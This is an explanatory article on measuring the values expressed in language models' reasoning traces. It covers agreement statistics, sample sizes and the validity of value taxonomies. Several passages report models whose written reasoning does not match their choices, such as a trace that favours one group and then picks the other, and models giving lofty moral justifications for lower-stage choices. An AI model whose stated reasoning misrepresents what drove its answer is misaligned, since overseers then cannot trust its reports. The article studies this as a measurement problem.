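# How reliably the values expressed in AI models' reasoning can be coded and measured

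## What it means to code a model's reasoning for values

Many large language models now write out some working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer a prompt. Some do this because the prompt asks for it, typically with an instruction to think step by step. Others, known as reasoning models, do it because their developers trained them to deliberate before every answer. In both cases the trace is readable prose, and when the question has a moral side, the trace tends to bring in values. Values are considerations about what is good, right or worth pursuing that bear on a choice, such as honesty or autonomy. An expressed value is one that a text states or implies, whether or not it governs what the model does.

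Coding turns such prose into data by assigning labels to each text according to written rules. These rules are set out in a codebook, which defines each label and when it applies. A value taxonomy is an organised list of values used as the labels. Social scientists have traditionally trained people to code interviews, reviews and online discussions. Much of the work is now passing to model judges, which are language models that receive the text and the labels in a prompt and return the labels they assign. A judge can code hundreds of thousands of texts, far more than a team of people could read.

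Developers want these measurements because they train models towards particular values and cannot be sure that the training worked. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Whether the models express those values is an empirical question, and Anthropic's *Values in the wild* gives a plain-language account of one large measurement. Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, proposes profiling a model's expressed values before and after release to catch unexpected shifts and perhaps trace them to training decisions. The written specifications can also be at fault. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. Where twelve leading models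 disagreed most, their responses violated the developers' specifications at rates 5 to 13 times higher, which suggests contradictions and gaps in the specifications.

All of that work coded models' answers. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, give a reason for coding the reasoning as well: a model may reach an acceptable decision through flawed reasoning, and then make a bad decision in a new case.

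### From prompts to a conclusion

Researchers first choose the prompts, which determines which values can appear. They can write dilemmas that set values against each other, as Samway and colleagues did with 640 variations on a self-driving car that must kill one of two groups. They can also sample the questions people ask in practice. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Claude and kept the 308,210 that a model classed as subjective, because purely factual exchanges are unlikely to contain value judgements. Neither kind of sample is a good substitute for the other. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were the most common values in the Claude conversations, but a model has little reason to express professionalism in a dilemma about who should die.

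Models answer differently from one run to the next, so a single reasoning trace per prompt is weak evidence; Samway and colleagues collected five from most models. The headings in a prompt can also affect the order in which models write. When the researchers asked models to decide first and explain afterwards, under the headings "Decision" and "Scratchpad", the models overwhelmingly wrote the scratchpad first, and the researchers had to rename it "Reasoning". The order is important because text that a model writes after its decision explains the decision and isn't a reasoning trace.

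The researcher then has to decide whether to code the whole trace, each step or each sentence, and this choice can change the results considerably. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, prompted models to reason in four steps and had a judge divide 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. In the three models they analysed most closely, the leading theory changed in 55 to 58 per cent of the moves from one step to the next, and fewer than one trace in five kept the same leading theory throughout. A single label for the whole trace would have missed most of these changes. Some of the changes may be small, because the leading theory commonly held only about 35 of the 100 points and a modest shift could put another ahead. The four steps were also set by the prompt rather than chosen by the models.

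A judge can choose values from a fixed list or name them in its own words. Huang, Durmus and colleagues used the second method and then grouped the resulting 3,307 values. How common a value appears depends on whether it is measured as a share of conversations or of labels. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of their conversations but made up only about 6 per cent of all labels, because each conversation carried about four values on average. Both figures are correct, but readers can easily mistake one for the other if the denominator isn't given.

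The last step is to draw a conclusion about the model, and researchers tend to word it more strongly than the labels justify. Even *Values in the Wild* defines values in two ways. Its abstract describes them as considerations "stated or demonstrated in model responses", while its introduction includes any consideration that "appears to influence" a response. Anyone can check what a response states, but the text may or may not reveal what influenced it. Huang, Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that conversations alone cannot fully determine the underlying values.

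### One trace and four claims

A trace in the appendix by Samway and colleagues shows how much the possible conclusions can differ. The car must spare either two homeless people or two executives. In a prompted scratchpad, the model writes that the groups are equal in number and differ only in socio-economic status, and that choosing on that basis "would be discriminatory and unethical". It writes that a coin flip would be morally preferable. Then, "lacking a true random mechanism", it chooses to spare the homeless people, reasoning that they may lack the resources to recover from injury, which makes their survival more critical. The judge saw this reasoning without the separate decision line. It picked four of the 16 rationales in the MoralLens taxonomy, in order of relevance: egalitarianism, saving the underprivileged, saving the vulnerable and picking randomly.

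At its weakest, such a label means only that the trace mentions the value. All four labels are defensible on this reading, and the judge had to establish nothing more, since it was asked to identify which rationales "are present" in the reasoning. A mention does not show that the model endorses the value, because a model can bring up a value to reject it, or because the prompt called for "consideration of relevant factors", as this one did.

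To say that the trace endorses a value is to make a further claim, that the model presents the value as a good reason. Here the model presents equal treatment, random choice and the vulnerability of the homeless people as good reasons, but these endorsements conflict. The model calls a choice by socio-economic status unethical, and two sentences later makes a choice based on what that status implies. A list of four labels doesn't show which values the model endorses or that the endorsements conflict. It also makes one consideration look like two, because saving the underprivileged and saving the vulnerable both rest on the same remark about recovering from injury.

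It is unclear whether any of these values decided the answer. Random choice did not, since the trace contains praise for a coin flip but no flip. Equal treatment gives no reason to pick either group. That leaves vulnerability, which the trace gives as the reason, but in the vignette one group dies and the other is spared, so it is unclear who would need resources to recover. The model may instead have picked the homeless people because they came first in the pair. In another trace from the same appendix, a model that had to choose between two criminals and two women treated the decision as essentially random and took "the first group as presented". Closer reading will not separate these explanations, but an experiment might, by swapping the order of the groups or changing who is in them and checking whether the decision changes.

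In another case from the same appendix, a model's choice contradicts its reasoning. Asked to choose between five men and five homeless people, the model wrote that it might be marginally preferable to pick the group with the higher perceived social standing, then chose the homeless people. The judge's labels were picking randomly and saving the underprivileged, although the reasoning had leaned toward the other group. A value label does not measure faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer.

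The way labels are counted can add to the problem. Samway and colleagues compare five ways of weighting the labels when a trace has several. One keeps only the top label, so for the homeless-or-executives trace it would record egalitarianism and discard vulnerability, the only consideration in the text that favours the homeless people. Their preferred method weights the labels 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in order of relevance, which would still give egalitarianism 48 per cent of the total.

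The most ambitious claim is that the model has a lasting disposition to act on the value. For this trace, that would mean a tendency to favour vulnerable people across many situations, including those where nobody has asked for moral reasoning. A single trace is almost no evidence of this, and even a large, consistent set of labels may describe only how the model tends to talk. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to score more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas from 13 models. The judges placed each response on Kohlberg's scale of moral development, a six-stage scheme from psychology whose upper stages appeal to abstract principles. About 86 per cent of the responses fell in the top two stages, and each model scored much the same whatever the dilemma. The justifications generally matched the choices, but some models regularly gave high-stage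 justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage, so their consistent moral language was a poor guide to what they would choose.

To test for a disposition, a researcher has to measure conduct separately from the statement of values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this. For each scenario, the model rates whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values. It then writes the advice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning, and the researchers compare the values in the advice with the ratings. This design still measures conduct only in dialogue, rather than in actions with consequences.

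### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent coding gives the same labels. Construct validity is how well those labels measure what they name. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of construct validity to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things that can't be verified directly, such as personality. Values can't be verified directly either. Agreement between coders is evidence of reliability, but people often take it as evidence of validity too.

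Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Understand Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (Matz, Peters and colleagues, 2024) used data from 964 speed dates to compare ChatGPT's predictions with those of human judges, and the predictions could be checked against whether each couple exchanged contact details. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) draws attention to a pattern in the results. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, but both correlated with the actual outcome at only about 0.12. Both the model and the people took negation as a sign of rejection, when in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. The agreement was modest, and the task was prediction rather than coding from a codebook, so the case shows that shared error can happen but not how often.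 Such error is harder to detect in reasoning traces, because there is seldom an independent outcome to check the labels against.

A judge can also score texts almost identically every time without measuring what it is meant to measure. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had one model score the concern about AI safety in 348 human-written submissions to a European Commission consultation. The scores were nearly identical across five runs, with agreement above 0.99 out of 1, but their correlation with the same stakeholders' answers to a survey question about their concern was 0.029, effectively zero. This was partly due to wording. The judge's prompt asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked to what extent respondents were concerned about them, so the judge coded mention and the survey recorded something closer to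 endorsement. The survey answers can't be taken as the truth either, because organisations consider how they will look when they write for regulators, and business associations in particular stressed the risks more in their submissions than in their survey answers. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina therefore treat the two as different measurements and do not rank one above the other.

The value of care shows what a valid label requires. Pita takes the definition of care from moral foundations theory (a psychological account of the basic kinds of moral concern) and breaks it into components. The text must present a sentient being as suffering, the author must treat the suffering as morally relevant and take a stance towards it, and the case must be distinct from neighbouring values such as fairness or loyalty. The remark about homeless people and their injuries arguably meets every condition except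 the last, where a careful coder would hesitate because concern for people who lack resources could equally be concern for fairness. If the coder still chose "care", a judge that reacted only to the word "injury" might fully agree with the coder without having checked any of these conditions.

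## How agreement between coders is calculated

Researchers usually report agreement between coders as a single number, and their choice of formula can change that number a great deal. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of texts to which two coders gave the same label:

Aₒ = texts with matching labels / all texts

Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but coders who guess will also agree on some texts. If they guess evenly between two labels, they agree half the time, and with three labels a third of the time, so a shorter list of labels raises the agreement expected from guessing. Guessing also produces more agreement when one label is much more common than the others. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes a collection of human dialogue in which 95 per cent of utterances are statements and the rest are requests for information.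 Two coders who guessed at those rates would agree on 90.5 per cent of the utterances, so 90 per cent agreement would be slightly worse than guessing.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₑ is the agreement that guessing would produce. To calculate it, the researcher finds the share of texts to which each coder gave a label, multiplies the two shares, and adds up the products for all the labels. The top of the fraction is the agreement the coders reached beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Kappa is suitable when two coders each give every text exactly one label and all disagreements are equally serious.

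Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average difference between labels that coders gave to the same text, and Dₑ is the average difference between labels drawn at random from everything the coders assigned. The researcher decides what counts as a difference, which lets alpha handle ranks and scores as well as categories. For two coders answering yes or no, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form:

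α = 1 − (n − 1) × m / (n₀ × n₁)

In this version, n is the number of labels (twice the number of texts), m is the number of texts on which the coders differ, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels. In Krippendorff's example, two coders agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095.

Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels, which is useful when a model judge sometimes fails to return a valid label. A text that only one coder labelled is excluded because there is no second label to compare. For three or more coders and no missing labels, many researchers use Fleiss' kappa, which is nearly the same as alpha for unordered categories. Papers often call it "kappa", although it isn't an extension of Cohen's formula. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each label, while Fleiss' kappa and alpha pool all the coders'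 labels. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling for reliability, because the question is usually whether the coding procedure would work with other coders. The choice seldom matters much. In one of their examples, Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and the pooled version is 0.341.

### A rare value and a common one

Suppose two coders read 200 reasoning traces and record whether each one expresses honesty. Both say yes to 10 traces and no to 170. Each coder also says yes to 10 traces that the other says no to. They therefore agree on 180 traces, or 90 per cent. Each coder says yes to a tenth of the traces, so the agreement expected by chance, Aₑ, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

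The same coders then look for helpfulness. Both say yes to 90 traces and both say no to 90. They again disagree on the other 20, with each coder saying yes to 10 of them. Agreement is still 90 per cent, but each coder now says yes half the time, so Aₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80.

| | Honesty (rare) | Helpfulness (common) |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes / split / both no | 10 / 20 / 170 | 90 / 20 / 90 |
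| Percentage agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Kappa is lower for honesty because the coders often disagree about where it occurs. One coder found honesty in only 10 of the 20 traces where the other did, compared with 90 of 100 for helpfulness. Artstein and Poesio show that when a label is rare and both coders use it equally often, kappa is close to the share of one coder's labels that the other also applied. The 170 traces in which neither coder found honesty raise percentage agreement a lot but kappa very little.

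Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, and it comes up constantly in coding values. In Anthropic's study of Claude's visible answers, even helpfulness, the most common value, appeared in under a quarter of conversations. Most of the other 3,306 values must have been far rarer.

### Is the fall in kappa a fault?

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa can be too low when raters agree about most cases. In Gwet's main example, two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both say yes to 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree 94 per cent of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet attributes this to kappa's chance term, Aₑ, which is the agreement that would result if both raters guessed about everybody. Real raters presumably guess only when they are unsure.

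Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For yes-or-no labels it is:

AC1 = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ), where Aₑ = 2p(1 − p)

Here, p is the average share of "yes" labels. Gwet reasons that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses and their labels then match. Gwet sets the probability of a match at one half and estimates the probability of guessing as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally common and close to 0 when nearly all labels are the same. For honesty, p is 0.1, so Aₑ is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88. For helpfulness, Aₑ is 0.50 and AC1 equals kappa at 0.80.

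Gwet tested the measures on simulated raters who guessed 5 per cent of the time and were otherwise always right, with the trait present in 95 per cent of cases. Kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32 to 39 per cent, while AC1 was within 1 per cent of it. The simulation favours AC1 because it assumes that every mistake comes from a random guess. People who code values also make mistakes without guessing. For example, a coder who reads the definition of honesty too narrowly will repeatedly mark it absent. Under Gwet's formula, labels this lopsided count as evidence that the coder rarely guessed.

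A better argument for Gwet's side is that kappa can fall even when the coders are no less accurate. Suppose two coders work independently and each labels 95 per cent of traces correctly, whether or not the value is present. Gwet's equations give a kappa of 0.81 if half the traces express the value, but only 0.45 if 5 per cent do.

The coders are equally skilled in both cases, but their labels are worse in the second, where only 5 per cent of traces express the value and half of the traces a coder marks as expressing it don't. Readers who want to know which traces express honesty should be told about this, and kappa gives some indication of it. To assess the coders' skill, researchers should measure their accuracy separately on traces with and without the value.

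Artstein and Poesio call the fall in kappa "justified" for a similar reason. They argue that reliable coders can tell categories apart, and that when nearly everything belongs to one category, coders can show this only by agreeing on the exceptions. In a later chapter, Artstein gives the example of a set of biology texts in which only about 1 per cent of the words belonged to passages about the renaming of genes. Two coders who each marked that share of the words, but none of the same ones, would still agree on 98 per cent of the text. Kappa would be about −0.01 and AC1 about 0.98. Gwet's example has the same weakness, since one rater said no to two people and the other to five, but they never said no to the same person.

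Several medical papers nevertheless support Gwet's view. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes kappa as biased under these conditions. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, applied both measures to diagnoses of personality disorders. For one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, which the paper describes as a change from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement. But those labels were devised for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1, although the review is otherwise favorable to that measure.

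The case for kappa is stronger when a value is rare, because AC1 can be high even if the coders never find the value in the same place. Researchers can avoid much of the argument by publishing the four counts, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

### Agreement of 97 per cent and a kappa of 0.14

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of the prevalence problem. GPT-5.4 assessed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three senior law students marked which of the four steps in the Court's legal test each assessment contained. The students coded legal steps rather than values, and they coded only the model's visible answers, not its hidden reasoning. All three agreed on 229 of 240 steps, or 95 per cent. The paper reports 97 per cent agreement, which is consistent with an average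 across pairs of students. Despite this high agreement, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.14.

Raina and colleagues call the low kappa an artefact because almost every step was present, which made chance agreement very high and left little room to improve on it. Their arithmetic is correct, but the published figures also imply that the three students never all marked the same step as missing. A kappa of 0.14 with 11 disputed steps means that they answered "no" only 13 times in 720 judgements. Each disputed step accounts for at least one "no", which leaves at most two, and a unanimous "no" would take three. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.4 usually followed the test, but almost no evidence that the students could agree on when the model had skipped a step.

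### How many texts a reliable estimate needs

Thirteen "no" answers are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. Researchers can show this uncertainty with a 95 per cent confidence interval, which for large samples is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so a study with a quarter as many texts has an interval about twice as wide. The table applies a standard formula, which Gwet reproduces, to the honesty and helpfulness examples, with the same proportions but different numbers of traces.

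| Traces coded | Honesty (kappa 0.44) | Helpfulness (kappa 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.01 to 0.90 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.24 to 0.65 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 to 0.54 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

With 40 traces, the coders would agree that honesty was present in only two, and the interval for kappa would run from chance level to nearly perfect agreement. To estimate kappa to within 0.1, a researcher would need about 830 traces for honesty but only 140 for helpfulness. Rare values therefore need much larger samples.

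Even these intervals may be too narrow when samples are small. In Gwet's simulations, the formula estimated only about a fifth of kappa's true variance with 20 cases and became accurate at around 100. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, which is doubtful when a study collects several traces from each prompt. Alpha has no simple variance formula, so researchers bootstrap it by drawing many new samples from the coded texts, with replacement, and recalculating alpha for each one. If several traces share a prompt, it makes sense to draw whole prompts, each with all its traces.

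Some papers report that kappa is significantly greater than zero. This shows only that the coders agreed more often than expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio, following Cohen, regard this as far too weak a test of reliability.

### Traces with several values

A trace often expresses more than one value, and coders may list different numbers of them. Researchers can treat each value as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate kappa or alpha for each, which shows exactly which labels cause trouble. To compare whole lists, they can use Jaccard overlap:

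J = labels both coders used / all labels either coder used

If one coder lists honesty, autonomy and care, and the other lists honesty, care and fairness, they share two of the four distinct labels, so the overlap is 0.50. Before averaging the overlap across traces, the researcher has to decide how to handle traces where neither coder found any value, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

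Jaccard overlap (J) doesn't correct for chance. If two coders both label every trace with helpfulness and one other value, but never the same other value, their overlap is always one label in three, or 0.33, although they've agreed on nothing that distinguishes one trace from another. Using 1 − J as the measure of difference in Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Any two lists in this example would overlap by at least 0.33, even if they came from different traces, so alpha would be zero or lower.

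Other measures of overlap are just as defensible. The Dice coefficient, which doubles the number of shared labels and divides by the combined length of the two lists, gives 0.67 for the lists that have a Jaccard overlap of 0.50. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (2006) adjusts Jaccard so that coders count as closer when one list contains the other than when the lists only partly overlap. The choice of measure can affect the results. When Artstein and Poesio had 18 people link expressions that referred to the same thing in human dialogues, alpha was 0.642 with Jaccard and 0.691 with Dice. In another of their studies, coders marked the passage that a word such as "that" referred to, and different ways of measuring the distance between passages gave alphas from 0.122 to 0.998 for the same annotations. Conventional cut-offs such as 0.667 and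 0.800 therefore mean little unless readers also know which distance measure was used.

### Ranks and intensity scores

Jaccard overlap ignores order. If one coder ranks honesty first, care second and autonomy third, and the other reverses the list, their overlap is 1 even though they disagree about what matters most in the trace. One solution is to weight the ranks, for example with the 1, 1/2 and 1/3 that Samway and colleagues used to combine a judge's ranked rationales. The researcher compares the two coders' weights for each value, then divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. The reversed lists then score 0.47.

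With some codebooks, coders instead rate how strongly a text expresses something, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. Plain kappa suits these ratings poorly because it treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. With the usual squared weights, a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used weighted kappa in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* to compare ratings of supportive messages people had written in text conversations, on questions such as how much a reply would make its recipient feel understood.

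Alpha can also treat some disagreements as larger than others, using a difference function suited to the scale. For ranks, the difference between two labels depends on how many of the coders' labels fall between them. For evenly spaced scores, it is the square of the gap between them. For one set of labels from four coders, Krippendorff calculates an alpha of 0.743 if the labels are unordered categories, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced scores. A researcher should therefore choose the scale based on what the labels mean, before seeing which one gives the highest alpha.

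Many studies report a correlation between coders' scores, but a correlation doesn't measure agreement. The formula subtracts each coder's average before comparing the scores, so a constant gap between the coders has no effect. Suppose one coder gives three traces scores of 1, 2 and 3 for care, and the other gives them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although the coders never give the same score. Alpha for evenly spaced scores is 0, because the average squared difference between their scores for the same trace is the same as between two scores picked at random from the pool.

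In the legal-reasoning study, Raina and colleagues also had three model judges score the assessments, and compared each judge's scores with the students' average. On conciseness, rated from 1 to 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same rank correlation with the students, at 0.24 and 0.23. But GPT-5.5's scores matched the students' on average, while Claude's were more than half a point lower.

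When scoring how comprehensively each step was handled, the judges agreed with each other more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but the correlations between their scores and the students' average were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a scoring pattern of their own and cannot replace people. That may be right, but the students agreed so little on these scores that their average is a noisy standard, and even an excellent judge's scores might correlate weakly with it.

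Whether a constant gap matters depends on how a study uses the scores. A judge that is always half a point too strict will still rank the models correctly if it scores all of them. But if the study reports the share of traces that score 4 or more for honesty, the same strictness will make every model look less honest.

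## Value taxonomies and whether their categories hold up

Coders can apply even a bad list of values consistently, so researchers need to test the list separately from the coders. Most studies of language models borrow lists from psychology or moral philosophy that were designed to describe people. A list has construct validity if it covers the values that texts express and coders can tell its categories apart. Values that the theory treats as related should also correlate in the data, and the labels should match other measures of the same value.

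### Schwartz's circle of values

The list of values that researchers most often apply to language models comes from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). Schwartz set out the list in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992). In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he explains that he started from theory rather than data. He argued that every society has to meet people's biological needs, coordinate their dealings with each other and keep its groups going. People turn these requirements into goals they can talk about, and Schwartz sorted the goals into ten values.

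| Value | Goal | What it shares with the next value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Interest in novelty and mastery |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Pleasant arousal |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Satisfaction centred on the self |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Superiority and esteem |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Using control to keep uncertainty at bay |
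| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Protecting order |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could harm others or break norms | Putting social expectations before the self |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Devotion to one's own group |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one often deals with | Concern for others |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Trust in one's own judgement, ease with diversity |

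The values form a circle, so the last row is next to the first. Neighbouring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, achievement is opposite benevolence because pursuing personal success often leaves less time for people who need help.

To test this, Schwartz had 25,863 people in 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students, rate 56 specific values such as "honest" or "social power" as guiding principles in their lives. For each of 97 samples, Schwartz mapped these specific values, placing two close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. All ten broader values formed separate regions in only 29 per cent of samples. In 84 per cent, each had either its own region or one it shared with a neighbour. The broad oppositions appeared much more consistently. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation)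 opposed conservation (security, conformity and tradition) in 96 samples, and self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposed self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) in 94.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into 19 values. They split broader values, such as security into personal and societal security, and added humility and face (the wish to protect one's public image). They then asked 6,059 people in ten countries how much they resembled the person in each of 57 short descriptions. A model with 19 separate values fitted the answers reasonably well, but only after the researchers dropped nine descriptions and moved another. In all 15 samples, benevolence and universalism also appeared in the reverse of the predicted order, so the order of neighbouring values is less certain than it looks in the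 usual diagram.

### Moral foundations and Ross's duties

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the first version of moral foundations theory in 2004, after looking through anthropology and evolutionary psychology for moral concerns that recur across societies. The standard list has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Jesse Graham, Haidt and colleagues turned it into a questionnaire, and in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011) they reported that answers from more than 34,000 people fitted five foundations better than simpler groupings. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality (wanting equal shares) and proportionality (wanting rewards to match contributions).

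In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed duties that thoughtful people recognise on reflection: fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. These are prima facie duties, meaning that each counts for or against an act but another may outweigh it. Ross did not claim that the list was complete. The best-known list derived from it is the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medical ethics: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Lists like these suit dilemmas because they name the considerations that someone would weigh against each other. But they rest on considered judgement, and Ross offered no survey data or other measurements to show that people distinguish between the duties.

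Researchers can also combine taxonomies, as Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*. They wrote 140 moral statements and assigned each statement one main Schwartz value, but allowed it several moral foundations because a single principle can raise several moral concerns.

### Do the lists cover what models write?

Suppose a reasoning trace includes the sentence "I should tell the user the truth, even if it upsets them." On Ross's list this belongs under fidelity, because Ross thought that entering a conversation involves an implied promise not to lie. Moral foundations theory has no foundation for honesty. In Schwartz's survey, "honest" is one of the items for benevolence, and it fell in the benevolence region in 94 per cent of samples. A coder using Schwartz's ten values would therefore give this trace the same label as one that praised loyalty to friends. The study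 could not then report how often a model appeals to honesty, even if its coders agreed on every label.

Schwartz checked the list for gaps. In 19 samples, local researchers added values they thought were missing, and almost all of these fell into an existing region. A possible eleventh value, spirituality, formed a region in only 42 per cent of samples, so Schwartz left it out. These are good tests of whether the list covers what people care about, but they can't show whether it covers the values models express.

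To find values that existing taxonomies leave out, researchers have to start from model text, as Anthropic did when it coded Claude's answers without a fixed list. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted values from models' visible output and grouped them statistically. One of their five groups contained objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic and neutrality, which have no obvious place among Schwartz's ten basic values.

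Coders also have to decide whose value a text expresses. Schwartz asked people what guided their own lives, and defined hedonism as pleasure for oneself. A model planning a user's holiday may write a lot about enjoyment, and the definitions don't settle whether this is hedonism, benevolence towards the user or just a description of what the user wants.

### Telling the ten values apart

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested whether people and models could recognise Schwartz's ten values in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. The texts came from existing collections, mostly of messages that were inappropriate or touched on sensitive topics, and none was a reasoning trace. For example, a text about people having to study and gain knowledge on their own has the reference label self-direction.

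The reference labels came from two models. ValueLlama, a model specialised in recognising values, labelled a pool of about 70,000 texts, and GPT-4.1-mini also labelled 43,165 of them. GPT-4.1-mini, which was allowed to answer "none", did so for about 19 per cent. The two models agreed on only a third of the texts. From that third, the researchers took the highest-scoring texts for each value and limited how many came from any one collection.

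Twelve human annotators then labelled the texts using a guide with definitions and examples. Two annotators read each text, and each had to pick exactly one value. They picked the same one for 62.4 per cent of the texts (Cohen's kappa 0.58). Both chose the reference label for 611 texts, one did for 339, and neither did for 50. The paper stresses that at least one annotator chose the reference label in 95 per cent of cases, but this is a lenient standard because only one of the two had to choose it.

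Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary text, because the selection favoured clear examples. But allowing only one label per text may have created some of the disagreement, since two people who both see security and conformity in a text can still differ over which is more prominent.

The researchers gave 21 models the names of the ten values, without definitions, and asked each for its top three. They excluded one model that returned too many invalid answers. Across the other 20, the first choice matched the reference label 68.3 per cent of the time, and the top three included it 89.2 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched the reference label for 85.9 per cent of texts, compared with 78.1 per cent for individual human labels. Two other models had picked the reference labels, so Gemma's higher score doesn't show that it codes better than the annotators.

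Eight confusions, each in a particular direction, recurred across models and were more common than the models' general preferences for certain labels would explain. Chetvergov and colleagues report the following rates in both directions:

| Values confused | First labelled as second | Second labelled as first |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism and benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation and hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
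| Conformity and security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition and conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Models also tended to label security as power and achievement as self-direction. The researchers read 62 texts on which at least half of the models had made the same mistake, and found that models had misread a concern for everyone as care between individuals, an inherited practice as obedience, and protective control as domination. The missing definitions may partly explain these errors. In everyday English, benevolence is kindness to anybody, but Schwartz limits it to people one regularly deals with, so a model given only the word could easily apply it to universalism too.

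The paper doesn't report which values the human annotators confused with each other. But all eight of the models' confusions persisted in the 611 texts where both annotators chose the reference label, so unclear texts can't fully explain them.

Some models made each confusion far more often than others. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 per cent of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B made the reverse mistake on 66 per cent of the stimulation texts. Changing the judge could therefore change which values appear common. Even with all 20 models pooled, the mistakes overstated openness to change (which here included hedonism) by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

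### Neighbouring values and the cost of merging them

Schwartz's theory predicts that coders will confuse neighbouring values. The ten values divide a circular continuum, much as colour names divide the spectrum, so coders can reasonably assign a text near a boundary to either value. Schwartz called this division "arbitrary" in his 1992 chapter, in a passage that he and colleagues later quoted.

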